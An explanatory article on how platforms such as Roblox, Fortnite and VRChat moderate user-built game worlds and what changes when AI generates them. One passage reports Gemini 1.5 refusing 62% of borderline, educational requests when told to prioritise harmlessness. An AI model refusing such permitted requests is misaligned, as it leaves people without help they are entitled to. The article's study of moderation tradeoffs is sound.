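# Moderating user-built game worlds, and what it teaches about AI-generated ones

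## What is a user-built game world, and what can be harmful in one?

A user-built game world is a game or virtual space that people make with a platform's tools and others can enter and act in. Roblox is the largest such platform and publishes the most about how it polices what its users build. Others are Fortnite, where players build "islands" with Epic Games' tools; Minecraft, whose players run their own servers; VRChat, a social space built around virtual reality; and Meta's Horizon Worlds. All of them depend on content moderation, which means finding material and behaviour that break the rules, then removing it, hiding it from children or punishing the people responsible.

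Moderators developed their methods for worlds that people built by hand. AI models can now write such games, generate a world as the player moves through it, and produce the characters' dialogue. Some older methods depend on things these worlds may lack, such as a finished game to inspect before anyone plays.

### How a world is made and run

In a small hypothetical Roblox game called Harbour Run, players steer boats between islands, deliver parcels, and spend the coins they earn on paint for their boats. Its creator builds it in Roblox Studio, the platform's editing program, partly from assets, which are single pieces of content such as images, sounds, 3D shapes or animations. The poster on the harbour wall and the foghorn are both assets. Each asset has an ID, and Roblox stores assets centrally so that creators can reuse them in other games. A bad poster can therefore appear in many places,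 but a single decision can remove it from all of them.

Scripts are short programs, written in a language called Luau, that control what happens in the harbour. In Harbour Run, one script pays out coins when a boat reaches the right pier, and another starts a storm every ten minutes.

The game engine, the software that simulates and draws the world, keeps all of this in a data model. Roblox's *Data model*, a page of its documentation for creators, defines the term as "a hierarchy of objects that describe everything about the place", a place being one 3D scene within a game. The poster's entry holds its position, size and image ID. Players' devices draw only what is in a branch of the hierarchy called Workspace. A creator can keep an entire map in a storage branch on the server until a script copies it into Workspace, as Harbour Run's creator does with the storm map. A visitor who looks around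 for a minute in fine weather therefore sees only part of the game. The visitor also cannot read the scripts that run on the server, because those never reach the visitor's device.

Publishing makes the game available to others. Roblox's *Client-server runtime* explains that when somebody plays the game, the company copies the creator's published data model and runs the copy on its own servers. The running copy then starts to differ from the published one as boats move, the storm map appears, and a player parks six crates in front of the lighthouse. The server keeps sending these changes to every player's device so that everyone sees the same harbour.

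Each running copy is a game instance, which Roblox also calls a server. Roblox scores the instances that have room and sends a new player to the one with the highest score. If Harbour Run allows eight players per instance and all eight places are taken, the ninth player gets a new copy, according to an answer in the developer-forum thread *How does Roblox handle server creation and player assignment?* Instances rarely fill up, according to the same answer, because connection delay and where a player's friends are also affect the choice of instance. A popular game therefore has many copies running at once, each with different players and, after a while, different objects in it.

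Each player also brings an avatar, the body that represents them in the game, with clothes and accessories that the creator of Harbour Run did not choose. Players can talk by text, which Roblox filters, or by voice. They hear each other better when their avatars are closer together.

### Who hosts, who publishes, who moderates

Other platforms have much the same parts, but they divide the responsibility differently.

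| Platform | Who runs the servers | Who may publish | Who moderates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roblox | Roblox | Age-checked users, with extra conditions for reaching under-16s | Roblox |
| Fortnite | Epic Games | Adults in Epic's developer programme | Epic Games |
| Minecraft servers | Whoever sets up the server | Whoever sets up the server | The operator, under rules from Mojang, the game's developer |
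| VRChat | VRChat | Users with a high enough "trust rank" | VRChat, world creators and groups |
| Horizon Worlds | Meta | Creators who use Meta's tools | Meta, with blocking and reporting by users |

After passing an age check and filling in a questionnaire about a game's content, a Roblox creator can publish it to players aged 16 and over. To reach younger players, the creator must also prove their identity or link a parent's account, have a subscription or pay a refundable fee, and have the game evaluated while older players try it. Games that have not passed the evaluation stay open to the older group. In October 2026 Roblox began to simplify the publishing process, cutting the questions from as many as 30 to as few as one, according to *Roblox、ゲーム公開時の質問が最大30問から「わずか1問」に* (2026), a report in the Japanese trade publication GameBusiness.jp.

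Epic requires more of the creator at the start. Epic Games' *Island Creator and Engagement Program in Fortnite Creative* sets a minimum age of 18, a first login to Fortnite at least 30 days before applying, and editing work on seven of the last 30 days. Epic Games' *Publishing from the Creator Portal in Fortnite Creative* then requires every island to pass one assessment of its assets and descriptions and another of its gameplay. Epic's moderators may review an island again if a player reports it, according to Epic Games' *Island Moderation Tips and FAQs in Fortnite Creative*.

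VRChat relies more on its users. Software gives each user a trust rank, which depends on time spent on the platform, content contributed, friendships and other factors, according to VRChat Wiki's *Trust Rank*. VRChat's *Why can't I upload avatars or worlds yet?* adds that staff cannot change a rank by hand. People ranked "User" or higher can publish a world to Community Labs, a section of uncurated worlds that VRChat puts behind a warning. If visitors seem to enjoy a world there and have no major issues with it, software makes it fully public. VRChat's *Creator Guidelines* let creators add their own policing systems to their worlds if they display the rules, but forbid any system that stops a user from leaving.

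Minecraft differs from the other platforms because the people who run its servers decide day to day what happens on them. Mojang Studios' *Community Standards for Minecraft* apply to every player, and Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, notes that child accounts start with multiplayer switched off. If a server ignores the standards, Mojang can block it entirely. According to GamesRadar+'s *15 years later, infamous Minecraft anarchy servers strengthen chat moderation* (2026), Mojang's enforcement team reportedly wrote to MinecraftOnline, the oldest public server, in October 2025, asking its moderators to oversee chat and behaviour or risk a block. Around the end of that year, 2b2t, a server famous for having almost no rules, banned hateful builds and began to filter chat, apparently also at Mojang's request.

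Horizon Worlds is harder to describe because Meta is rebuilding it. In March 2026, the company decided to take it off VR headsets and make it a mobile product, but within days it chose to keep headset support for worlds on the older engine. Meta's *Our Renewed Focus in 2026* (2026) reports that creators had made more than 2,000 mobile-only worlds in about a year. *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR* (Luna, 2026) reports that most worlds will move to Horizon Create, an app where people can build, publish and play mobile games with the help of AI tools. A companion web editor, Horizon Studio, was still in closed testing in November.

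### Where the harm can lie

The simplest case is a single bad asset. The poster in Harbour Run might be an image of child sexual abuse, and a check on that file alone could find it, without any information about the rest of the game. Roblox's *Policies & Procedures Governing Content Moderation* describe such a check on every image that creators upload for their games. When the check identifies abuse material, Roblox automatically reports the image to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

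The assembled world and its rules can also be harmful, even if every asset would pass moderation on its own. GamesRadar+'s *Roblox takes down controversial doomscrolling game* reports that Roblox removed a game that rewarded players for watching "a continuous feed of content", saying such games are unsuitable for younger users. Harbour Run could likewise become harmful without any new images if its creator added a script that sold mostly empty mystery parcels for real money.

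Players' conduct can also be harmful. Three players can trap a fourth in a corner of the harbour using only the boat controls that the creator gave them for delivering parcels. In virtual reality, such conduct can be much more intimate. *Trust and Safety in Social XR* (Redeker, Pfannenschmidt and colleagues, 2026), which compares VRChat and Horizon Worlds, describes simulated groping and avatars that follow a user around. People who wear a headset often identify closely with their avatar and experience these acts as violations of their own personal space. The acts are also difficult to report because they are over quickly.

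Talk between players is the most familiar source of harm, but in a game, whether a message is harmful can depend on the scene around it. In an example from Roblox, a child's avatar looks like a pig, and another user types "This looks just like you!" The avatar and the sentence are each harmless alone, but together they form an insult that a filter checking only the text would miss.

Most of what Roblox flags as threats and bullying, hate speech, or violent extremism is text or voice chat. Under AB 587, a Californian transparency law, Roblox reported 15.2 million flagged items across these three categories, including 13.6 million chat messages, 1.2 million voice items, 358,023 images, and 673 3D models. These counts are a poor guide to where players suffer most, because people send far more messages than they upload models, and software can scan a sentence more easily than it can interpret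 players' actions, such as three boats surrounding a fourth.

### How to measure a check

Roblox users send about 6 billion chat messages a day, according to the Entertainment Software Association. People cannot read everything, so platforms use classifiers, which are models that decide whether a piece of content breaks a given rule. Judging how good a classifier is requires at least three measures.

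Suppose the creators of many harbour games upload 1,000 posters, and 20 of the posters break the rule against hateful symbols. The classifier flags 25 posters, of which 15 break the rule and 10 are harmless.

- Recall is the share of real violations that the classifier catches: 15 out of 20, or 75%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are real violations: 15 out of 25, or 60%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier wrongly flags: 10 out of 980, or about 1%.

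The last two are easy to confuse. Two in five of the flags here are mistakes even though the false positive rate is only 1%, because harmless posters outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1. Many classifiers produce a score, and the platform chooses how high the score must be before it acts. Lowering that threshold tends to catch more bad posters but also flag more harmless ones.

Recall is the hardest of the three to measure. A platform can estimate precision by having people review the posters it flagged. To estimate recall, it also has to find the five it missed, which means searching the 975 unflagged posters.

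### Three ways AI enters

AI can write a game for an ordinary engine. A creator describes Harbour Run in a few sentences, and a model produces its objects and scripts, much as Roblox already offers to turn a text prompt into a working vehicle. A platform can still inspect those objects and scripts before it lets players in.

AI can also generate the world during play. A model that does this is called a world model, and it produces what the player sees next from the preceding scene and the player's actions. A place in the world, such as the far side of an island, may not exist in any form until a player goes there.

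AI can also play a character in an otherwise conventional world. In Harbour Run, a generative model might write the harbour master's answers on the spot, whatever the players ask. The creator would not have written those answers and could not show them to a moderator in advance.

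## Why is a harmful world harder to recognise than a harmful picture or message?

A picture or message is complete when somebody posts it, so a moderator can see all of it. Platforms developed most of their moderation methods for posts of this kind. Roblox mainly adapted its methods from social media, where they deal with static text, images and video, according to *Improving Family Co-Play Experiences through Family-Centered Design* (2026). In a game world, however, players combine the parts, the contents change during play, and much of what happens leaves no record.

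### Approved parts can add up to something forbidden

Roblox gives the example of two shirts that a player can wear in layers. One has "CK" on the sleeve and the other has "FU" on the torso. A moderator who sees either shirt alone has no reason to reject it, but an avatar wearing both displays a profanity. Likewise, a black suit, an armband and a moustache each comply with the rules, but a player can combine them to resemble Adolf Hitler.

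The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of items. A catalogue of 1,000 approved items contains 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. Avatars can wear up to six layers of clothing, according to Roblox's *Layers of Genius Behind Layered Clothing*, and 1,000 items make about 1.4 quadrillion sets of six. If checking each combination took a thousandth of a second, software would need about eight minutes for the pairs, two days for the triples and more than 43,000 years for the sets of six. Approving one more item would add 1,000 pairs and 499,500 triples.

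A platform can avoid most of this work by checking only the outfits that players put on. Roblox relied on user reports to find bad combinations until January 2026, when it began scanning the whole avatar after every change, according to Roblox's *Safety Snapshot* (2026). Players changed their avatars about 274 million times a day in 2025, which is a lot to scan but a tiny fraction of the possible outfits.

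Outfits are also simpler than worlds, because an avatar wears a short list of items in fairly fixed positions. In Harbour Run, by contrast, a player could arrange identical crates into a hateful symbol, and a list of the objects would show only crates. Even a flat picture can change when a creator wraps it around a 3D shape, because the shape's maker decides which part of the picture goes where and can rearrange pieces of a harmless image into a different one.

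Software must also understand what a combination means. Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* with sets of pictures that are harmless on their own. One set shows scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down, which together suggest a suicide by overdose. The test contained 287 harmful sets and 287 harmless ones. Four commercial moderation services caught between 10% and 30% of the harmful sets. These services take one image at a time, so the researchers pasted each set into a single picture.

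General-purpose AI models did much better. GPT-5.4 caught 76% of the harmful sets, and Claude Opus 4.6 caught 94% but wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones. Both models had helped to label the data, which may have inflated their scores. A small model that Lv and colleagues trained for the task caught 92% of the harmful sets and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones, but the test sets were much like those it was trained on.

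In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in how models judge pairs of an image and a sentence. A photograph of a rooftop and a remark about wondering what falling feels like are each harmless, but together they suggest self-harm. Models classified about 90% of pairs correctly when the image and the text were both plainly unsafe, but only 20% to 55% when just the combination was unsafe. In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had judged the image and the text correctly when it saw them separately. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

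### A reviewer sees only some of the states

A game's state is everything true of it at one moment, such as which objects exist, where they are, which doors are open and how many coins each player holds. Twenty doors that can each be open or shut allow more than a million arrangements (2^20). Besides the storm map, the creator of Harbour Run could put a cellar under the lighthouse that opens only after a player has delivered 50 parcels. A reviewer who plays for ten minutes would probably never learn it exists.

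Research on finding bugs in games suggests how much people miss. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) compared three professional testers with an AI agent on 20 quests from two commercial online role-playing games. The testers finished every quest, but on average they reached only 27% of the recorded states in one game and 41% in the other. The agent finished 95% of the quests and reached 72% and 74% of the states. It keeps a map of where it has been and steers towards states it has not tried. In one place it passed through a wall into an empty area outside the visible world, which the testers never found because they followed the expected route.

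These percentages probably understate the difficulty for a moderator. The researchers counted only coarse states, such as whether a character's health was high, medium or low, and a full count would be far larger. The testers also had a description of each quest, and nobody was trying to hide anything from them. Someone building a room for forbidden content can hide it behind a trigger that no ordinary player would try, such as sounding the foghorn seven times.

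Finishing a quest proves only that one route through it works, as Mu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Large Language Model-Based Framework for Automated Game Quest Testing*. Their method has a language model play a quest repeatedly, builds a graph of the states the model reaches, and calculates efficient test routes through the graph. A state the model never reaches is not in the graph, so the method cannot plan a route to it.

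A reviewer who approved Harbour Run on Monday may know little about what players see on Friday, because a game can change after it is checked. Large commercial games may go through hundreds of quest changes in a week, according to Mu and colleagues. On Roblox, creators can publish an update at any time, and some games let players draw or build things that the creator never published. An object can also load an image from elsewhere on the platform during play.

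### The same objects can make a battle or a massacre

Two games could use the same parts: a ruined street, rifles, figures that fall when hit, and a score counter. In one, players join either side of a 1944 battle and score points for capturing ground. In the other, the street copies the site of a real mass shooting, the player takes the gunman's role, and each victim adds a point. A moderator who compared lists of the games' objects would find almost no difference.

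Whether a game world is harmful depends partly on its scripts, which determine whom a player can shoot and what earns points. It also depends on facts outside the game. To identify a re-creation of a real attack, a moderator has to recognise the street, know what happened there, and notice that the figures stand where the victims stood.

Platform rules depend on the same kind of judgement. Roblox lists mass violence among the real events that its rules restrict, and its chief executive has described a zero-tolerance policy on re-enacting tragedies, as IBTimes UK's *Virtual Recreation of Sandy Hook Elementary School Shooting Found on Roblox* reports. Rules that Roblox filed with the state of California also forbid supporting, condoning or glorifying mass shootings. A moderator cannot identify glorification by looking for a particular object, because a memorial might reproduce the same street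 as a game that celebrates the attack. Blocking names is also unreliable, since a block on the name Christchurch, where a gunman attacked two mosques in 2019, would stop players from discussing or recreating the city for innocent reasons, as Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2022) notes.

A single gesture can be just as ambiguous. For *HarassGuard*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a virtual-reality room in which players hit pigs with a hammer. Swinging the hammer at a pig is part of the game, but swinging it at another player's avatar is harassment. They asked 14 volunteers to act out harassment and normal play in this and three other rooms, and cut the usable recordings into 3,408 ten-second clips.

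They then asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to distinguish harassment from normal play. With a short instruction, it was right 67% of the time. Adding definitions of the different kinds of harassment raised that to 81%, and further training and a prompt to reason in steps raised it to 88%. But about 76% of the clips showed harassment, so a program that always answered "harassment" would have been right about 76% of the time. A conventional video model, trained on more clips and given no written context, also reached 88%. GPT-4o's best score was 69% when it also had to name the type of behaviour.

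The models would find harmful acts harder to recognise in real rooms. Lee and colleagues removed clips in which walls or tables hid much of the action. They also removed clips with more than two people, because the models confused the avatars. The setting mattered less to the people who played the victims, who rated the acts about equally unpleasant whether they were playing a game or just talking, although 14 volunteers are too few to settle the question.

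### The evidence can disappear

A moderator who receives a complaint about a message can read the message. Roblox keeps records of text and voice chat, but it acknowledges that it often has no such record of other behaviour. When it tried adding screenshots to players' reports, overlapping avatars sometimes prevented staff from telling which account had broken the rules.

A screenshot also loses movement. Players can make their avatars perform emotes, which are short preset animations such as a bow or a dance. A player might repeat a harmless bow while their avatar is pressed against another, so that the two seem to be having sex. A single frame may show only two avatars standing close together. Roblox has been working on recording a sequence of moments for such cases.

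Some things a player sees never exist on the server. A script running on a player's device can change that device's copy of the world without changing any other. In Harbour Run, such a script could show one player an obscene poster while the other seven see a timetable. If that player complained, a recording made on the server would contain only the timetable.

Another problem is that some physical effects on Roblox do not repeat exactly, so replaying players' saved inputs might not reproduce what happened. Roblox's *Network ownership* explains that the engine divides physics calculations between the server and the players' devices, which makes objects respond faster. A player's device may calculate where the player's boat goes and send the result to the server. Roblox warns that it cannot verify these calculations and that a cheating player can send false results.

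Roblox's *Server authority model* describes a different arrangement that creators can now choose. The server keeps control of important objects, and each device predicts their movement and corrects itself when its prediction differs from the server's result. This should give a more reliable account of which boat rammed which, but it would not preserve a poster that only one device displayed.

When a player reports something, Roblox collects evidence on that player's device, because that is the only place where it can capture what the player saw. Someone who tampers with the device could fabricate the evidence, so the company checks the evidence against other signals.

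Platforms could record more data, but players would lose some privacy. Lee and colleagues report that an earlier system, HardenVR, detected punches, slaps and similar acts with more than 98% accuracy in its own tests, using avatar and hand positions and the buttons players pressed. Its accuracy fell sharply without the button data. Lee and colleagues chose to use only video because precise records of how people move can identify them permanently.

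### Where more computing power helps

More computing power helps most when the problem is quantity. With enough of it, a platform can scan every outfit that players put on and send many AI agents through a game again after each update. It can also inspect whole scenes during play, which Roblox's *Safety Snapshot* describes as a way to catch combinations that checks on single objects miss. More storage can preserve evidence that would otherwise disappear, but only of events that the platform recorded. Every game instance also has its own data model, which can take up gigabytes.

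The battle and the massacre are hard to tell apart because the games look alike, not because there is too much to check. Adding checks can reduce misses but increase false alarms. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models*, studied software that turns a picture into a 3D object, which someone could print as a weapon. Ordinary image moderation caught at most 27% of the dangerous inputs. Combining several safeguards let through less than 1% of the harmful shapes, but also blocked 11% of the harmless ones. In a game, even correctly identifying a knife would not show that it is harmful, because it may be a legitimate prop.

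Current safety models often make the same mistake with fiction and history. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) reports a test on 428 image-text pairs that look alarming in part but are harmless as a whole, including fictional scenes. The best model wrongly flagged 43%, and Nemotron-Guard-3.5 flagged 78%. The test's designers chose difficult pairs, so the rate on ordinary material would be lower, but a platform full of pretend battles has a lot of difficult material.

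Changing a model's instructions may only replace one kind of error with another. When Palaskar and colleagues told Gemini 1.5, an older Google model, to put harmlessness first, it refused 91% of unsafe requests but also 62% of borderline ones, such as questions about sensitive subjects asked for educational reasons. When they told it to put helpfulness first, it refused only 10% of the borderline requests, but only 54% of the unsafe ones.

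Better models should narrow this gap, since the strongest models in these tests are already far better at judging combinations than the commercial moderation services are. People do not fully agree either. In the same research, an individual annotator matched the majority on whether a pair was unsafe about 94% of the time, compared with 83% for the best model. Some of the remaining disagreement is about what a platform should allow. For example, somebody has to decide whether a memorial may let visitors walk the gunman's route before a model can distinguish it from a massacre game.

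## How do platforms check what users build before others can enter it?

A platform has to decide what it allows before anyone can check a game. Many companies publish these rules in a code of conduct, which lists forbidden behaviour and usually the penalties for it. Jiang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Codes of Conduct for Online Safety in Video Games at Scale*, looked for codes for all 9,586 online multiplayer games they identified on Steam, the largest shop for PC games. A language model with web search proposed pages for each game, and software discarded those that were not on official sites. A smaller model, trained on passages the researchers had labelled by hand, then sorted the text by topic.

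A search found codes for only 350 games, or fewer than 4%. The true share of games with written rules is probably higher, because the search ignored rules inside terms of service and anything not in English. Games with codes had about ten times as many player reviews as the average. Codes were also more common among games rated for adults (7.7%) than among those rated for all ages (2.3%).

Among small and medium-sized games, those with codes of conduct drew more complaints about toxic players. Jiang and colleagues suggest that studios adopt codes in response to trouble. The data cannot confirm this explanation, but they contain no evidence that publishing a code improves behaviour.

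A large majority of the codes forbid harassment, hate, inappropriate content and cheating, but only 24% mention children. Rules about harassment and hate are worded similarly across games, while rules about trading or disruptive play are more specific. Passages on inappropriate content mention punishments more than twice as often as they mention ways to find violations. To enforce such a rule, a platform still needs some way to check an actual poster against it.

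### Checks on single assets

When the creator of Harbour Run uploads the poster and the foghorn, Roblox automatically reviews them before they appear on the platform. It reviews videos and meshes (the surfaces of 3D objects) the same way.

The most reliable check compares a new file with material that people have already judged. Software reduces a picture to a short code, called a hash, which changes little if someone resizes the picture or slightly alters its colours. It then looks for that code in a list made from known images of child sexual abuse. Matching produces few false alarms, but it cannot recognise new photographs or newly generated images, because they are not on the list. Roblox also uses matching to block uploads of copies or near copies of things it has removed.

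A classifier can label a picture that nobody has seen before. It learns from examples, so it may miss an extremist emblem that was rare in its training data, or flag a harmless badge that looks similar.

Software can turn speech into text and check the words, or compare music with a catalogue of recordings. Roblox's moderation policy specifically mentions scanning audio for copyright infringement. Any check on the file alone can also miss abuse, because a script can change the speed at which a clip plays. A clip that sounds like a foghorn during review might turn out to be a slur when the game plays it at a different speed.

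A 3D model is harder still to check because it looks different from every side. One method is to render it (draw it as a camera would see it) from perhaps a dozen angles and run an image classifier on the pictures. Adding more angles would catch shapes that are recognisable only from an unusual one, but it would take more computing. The pictures still wouldn't show an obscene shape inside a boat's closed hull, which players would see if a script later made the hull transparent.

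Even perfect checks on every asset would miss harmful combinations of harmless parts, so a platform also has to check the whole game.

### Checks on the assembled game

Each time a creator publishes or updates a game, Roblox runs tools that look for problematic language, content that breaks its policies, and possible ways around its filters. Staff then review the games the tools flag.

A scanner can search Harbour Run's scripts for slurs, known malicious code or the IDs of banned images. A script can easily evade a simple search by joining two halves of a word or adding two numbers to produce an image ID. Running a test copy of the game can expose these tricks, but only if the test triggers them.

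Automated checks also have a mathematical limit, because no program can determine for every script whether it will ever do a particular thing. A platform can refuse code that hides its purpose, but it would then also reject code that creators scramble only to stop others from copying it.

Human reviewers can understand things these tools miss, such as whether a ruined street depicts a battle or a massacre. But they are slow, and they explore only part of a game. Roblox sends them mainly what its tools flag or users report, so a harmful game that is neither flagged nor reported may never reach them. Creators can appeal against Roblox's decisions, and those in the European Union can also take disputes to an independent body.

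### Who rates a game, and who checks the rating

A maturity rating indicates which ages a game suits. On Roblox, it is based on a questionnaire that the creator fills in. Under Roblox's *Content maturity and compliance*, the answers must reflect the most extreme thing a player could encounter, even if it appears only once. The game then receives one of four labels: Minimal, Mild, Moderate or Restricted. Only players aged 18 and over can enter a Restricted game.

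Suppose the creator of Harbour Run adds pirates. If a defeated pirate disappears, the violence is mild, but realistic injuries would make it moderate. The creator must disclose the mystery parcels sold for real money and the harbour master whose lines come from a generative model, and must also say whether that character remembers players from earlier sessions. A blackboard on which players can draw anything would restrict the game to people aged 16 and over.

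However, building with 3D objects does not count as free-form creation, so players could arrange Harbour Run's crates into a hateful symbol even though its creator had nothing to disclose. The rating also does not cover the clothes and accessories that players bring with them.

Roblox looks for false answers by regularly reviewing questionnaires and following up on user reports. In the discussion below Roblox's *Updates to Content Maturity and Compliance Moderation Policies*, an employee wrote that moderators "do play through every experience they give feedback on". This suggests that moderators play the games they reject, but it doesn't show how many games they play overall. If Roblox finds a wrong answer, it can remove the game's label, which makes the game unplayable until the creator answers again. Repeated errors can lead to suspension.

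Creators in the same discussion described some rating decisions that were too strict and others that were too lenient. One had removed all blood and weapons, but moderators still rejected the game's rating three times. The same creator reported seeing violent shooting games labeled for all ages, with 20,000 people playing at once. In another forum thread, *Maturity & Compliance Questionnaire rejections are unclear and inaccurate*, a creator could not find out how to appeal. Forum complaints cannot show how common such errors are, but they suggest that honest creators sometimes struggle to get the right label.

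One of these mistakes is especially hard to undo. A creator declared strong language in an almost empty test project and reported being unable to remove the resulting age restriction. Roblox's rules still do not let creators change a Restricted label.

Self-rating works best for creators who want to follow the rules. Someone who hides a forbidden room can also lie about it on the questionnaire, as a creator pointed out when Roblox made ratings compulsory. The questionnaire may still help, because a false answer gives Roblox a clear reason to act against the game or the account.

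### What happened to games without a rating

Roblox once let people play unrated games, which it labeled "Maturity: Unknown" and gave a minimum age of 13. Roblox's *Important Updates* (2025) gave creators until September 30, 2025 to fill in the rating questionnaire, which the company expected to take less than five minutes. In early October, Roblox reported that more than 100 million unrated games had become unplayable.

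There were very many of these games, but they had accounted for only about 1.5% of daily playing time. Most were presumably abandoned, unfinished or almost unknown. An obscure game can still be dangerous if somebody sends a child a link to it, so playing time alone understates the benefit of closing them.

The main harm was to old games whose creators had left. Roblox set up a process to rate more than 200,000 of these itself, about one for every 500 games that became unplayable. It chose them partly by how often people had visited them or marked them as favourites. Creators objected that small but historically interesting games would disappear. Creators who were still active could restore their games at any time by completing the questionnaire.

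When Roblox shortened the questionnaire a year later, it also made the basic rating much less informative. A game whose creator reports no age-restricted content now receives the label "Content May Vary", and in most regions it opens immediately to players aged 16 and over, as GameBusiness.jp reports. Before younger players can enter, Roblox still requires the full questionnaire and several other checks.

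### How a new game reaches children

In June 2026, Roblox (2026) completed the global launch of two account types for younger users. Roblox Kids is for ages 5 to 8 and Roblox Select is for ages 9 to 15, with some variation by region. Each has its own catalogue of games, so a creator can release Harbour Run to a few friends, then to older players, and only later to children.

| Audience | What the creator needs | What the game needs |
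|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 invited testers | An age check showing the creator is at least 9 | No completed evaluation |
| Ages 16 and over | An age check and an account in good standing, at least two days old | An answer to the question about age-restricted content |
| Ages 9 to 15 (Select) | Stronger verification, two-step login, and a subscription or refundable fee | A Minimal, Mild or Moderate label and a completed evaluation |
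| Ages 5 to 8 (Kids) | The same as for Select | A Minimal or Mild label and a completed evaluation |

For the stronger verification, Roblox asks adults for government ID and uses facial age estimation for creators under 18. These requirements make it harder to replace a banned account. Roblox's *New Publishing Requirements & Evaluation Process for Games* (2026) reports that rules introduced in late 2025 significantly reduced spam and violations, but gives no figures. Roblox also dropped one of those rules, which required creators to have spent money on the platform, after seeing signs that bad actors were trying to get around it.

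The evaluation begins with a trial among players aged 16 and over. Roblox's software examines activity in the game and any player reports, while the company checks that the maturity label is right. Games do not qualify if they are mainly places to socialise, allow free drawing or focus on a sensitive political or social issue. Games made with Build, Roblox's AI creation tool, also need this extended review before they can enter Select.

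To complete the trial, a game needs plays from 100 different "highly engaged" players within 60 days. Roblox counts people whose accounts are old enough, who have spent enough time in the game and who have recently bought something on the platform, though not necessarily in that game. The spending condition makes it expensive to fake an audience with bots. It also excludes plays by people who never pay from the count.

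In August 2026, Roblox still required 500 such plays. It had said it was starting cautiously to gather enough data to judge games accurately, so the lower threshold lets more games through on less evidence. Suppose Harbour Run has a cellar full of forbidden posters that one player in 100 finds. If players explore independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 99% with 500 players and 63% with 100. If only one player in 1,000 finds it, the chances fall to 39% and 10%.

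These figures are only illustrative. Many other people may play during the trial, which would make it more likely that someone finds the cellar. Even then, a player would have to report it or the software would have to recognise what it contains. A creator could also keep the cellar locked until the trial was over.

### Review everything first, or start with a small audience?

Epic Games reviews Fortnite islands before it releases them to the public. Creators can test an unfinished island with up to 50 invited people, according to Epic Games' *Adding Playtesters in Fortnite Creative*. To publish the island, they complete six screens in Epic's submission process, and it then goes to moderation.

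One check is a questionnaire from the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which turns a single set of answers into the age ratings used in different regions. Epic Games requires Fortnite creators to complete it before moderation (*Creative Islands*) and to retake it if an update would change any answer (*IARC Overview and FAQs in Fortnite Creative*). Roblox also plans to adopt IARC ratings. These would be more familiar to parents than Roblox's own labels, but they would still depend on what creators disclose. Jiang and colleagues note that age ratings also do not cover how players treat one another.

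VRChat also starts with a limited audience, the people who choose to visit its uncurated Community Labs. It decides whether to make a world fully public based partly on how much these visitors enjoy it, but their enjoyment is weak evidence of safety, since some people may enjoy a world because it breaks the rules. VRChat and Horizon Worlds have also relied on creators to label worlds that contain mature material, so false labels are a problem for them too.

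Reviewing everything before release means players don't have to act as testers. But it makes every creator wait, and the platform must either review each update too or accept that the version it approved will soon be out of date. The review also happens before the public has explored the island. A platform with many new games would have to hire many reviewers, shorten each review or rely more on software.

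In a staged release, real players may try things that a reviewer would not, but they are also the first players exposed to harmful games. On Roblox, they include minors aged 16 and 17. Invited testers can be younger, because a creator as young as 9 can invite friends of a similar age to a game that has not completed the evaluation. Roblox's usual reporting and safety measures apply during these tests, and parents can stop children under 16 from taking part.

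Staged access hurts creators mainly by reducing their audience. Roblox admits that new games may take longer to grow, and that games meant only for young children may take longest because they must first attract older players. Several creators in a June 2026 Roblox forum discussion said they had lost players or expected to. Roblox also began offering ads aimed at the highly engaged players creators need, and warned that these might cost more than ordinary ads. The company therefore earns money when creators advertise to reach its safety threshold, although they can also reach it without advertising.

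The direct fees are smaller for most people. A creator without a subscription pays 1,000 Robux, Roblox's virtual currency, for each game. Roblox refunds this after 90 days unless it has permanently removed the game for a severe violation. When Roblox first announced a subscription requirement in April, one creator objected to paying $60 a year to keep old, unprofitable games available. Roblox gave about 100,000 established creators six months free and later added the refundable fee as an alternative.

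Roblox also lets creators skip the trial by paying for an expedited review, which takes up to 48 hours and can happen while the game is still private. The refundable fee was 100,000 Robux at launch, which one creator valued at roughly $880 to $1,000, and has since fallen to 50,000. Roblox said it hoped to reduce the fee as its systems grew, which suggests that its review capacity is limited. Creators who can't afford the fee would usually have to find 100 suitable players instead.

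Neither route leads to permanent approval. A game that qualified through the trial must keep attracting highly engaged players to stay in the children's catalogues. In July 2026, Roblox lowered the number required over 60 days from 100 to 25, according to its *Weekly Recap* (2026). The rules can also change after a game qualifies. PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox restricts reward-driven media feeds in Kids and Select* reports that when Roblox restricted games that reward children for watching media feeds, it decided to remove existing games that broke the new rule from both catalogues until their creators redesigned them. Those creators can ask for another review without having to attract the required number of engaged players again.

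## How do platforms watch a world while people are in it?

A review before release covers only what the creator has published. Once Harbour Run is open, players arrive in new outfits, paint flags and stack crates into shapes that nobody has checked. Platforms therefore also use live moderation, which checks what happens in a game instance while people are playing in it. Text and voice chat have their own filters. For everything else in the scene, platforms depend on automatic checks, players' reports, human moderators, and tools that let players protect themselves.

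### How Roblox judges a whole scene

Early in 2026, Roblox launched what it calls real-time multimodal moderation, in which software assesses avatars, text and 3D objects together.

Roblox's software starts by periodically capturing what players see on their screens, as the company's chief safety officer, Matt Kaufman, explained in Khaleej Times' *How safe is 'Roblox' for kids?* (2026). These images can reveal a hateful symbol made of crates.

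A group of AI models then analyzes the captured scene as a whole. In a game that allows free drawing, for example, the models analyze the drawing together with nearby avatars and the surroundings, according to Knutsson in *Parents warned about child safety issues on Roblox after kidnapping case*.

The software also analyses how avatars move and interact. Kaufman told Khaleej Times that normal play follows certain patterns and that departing from them can signal misconduct. Most avatars in Harbour Run travel between boats and piers, so two that stay pressed together behind the lighthouse for ten minutes would stand out. But the players might be friends who have stopped to talk, so unusual movement is weak evidence by itself.

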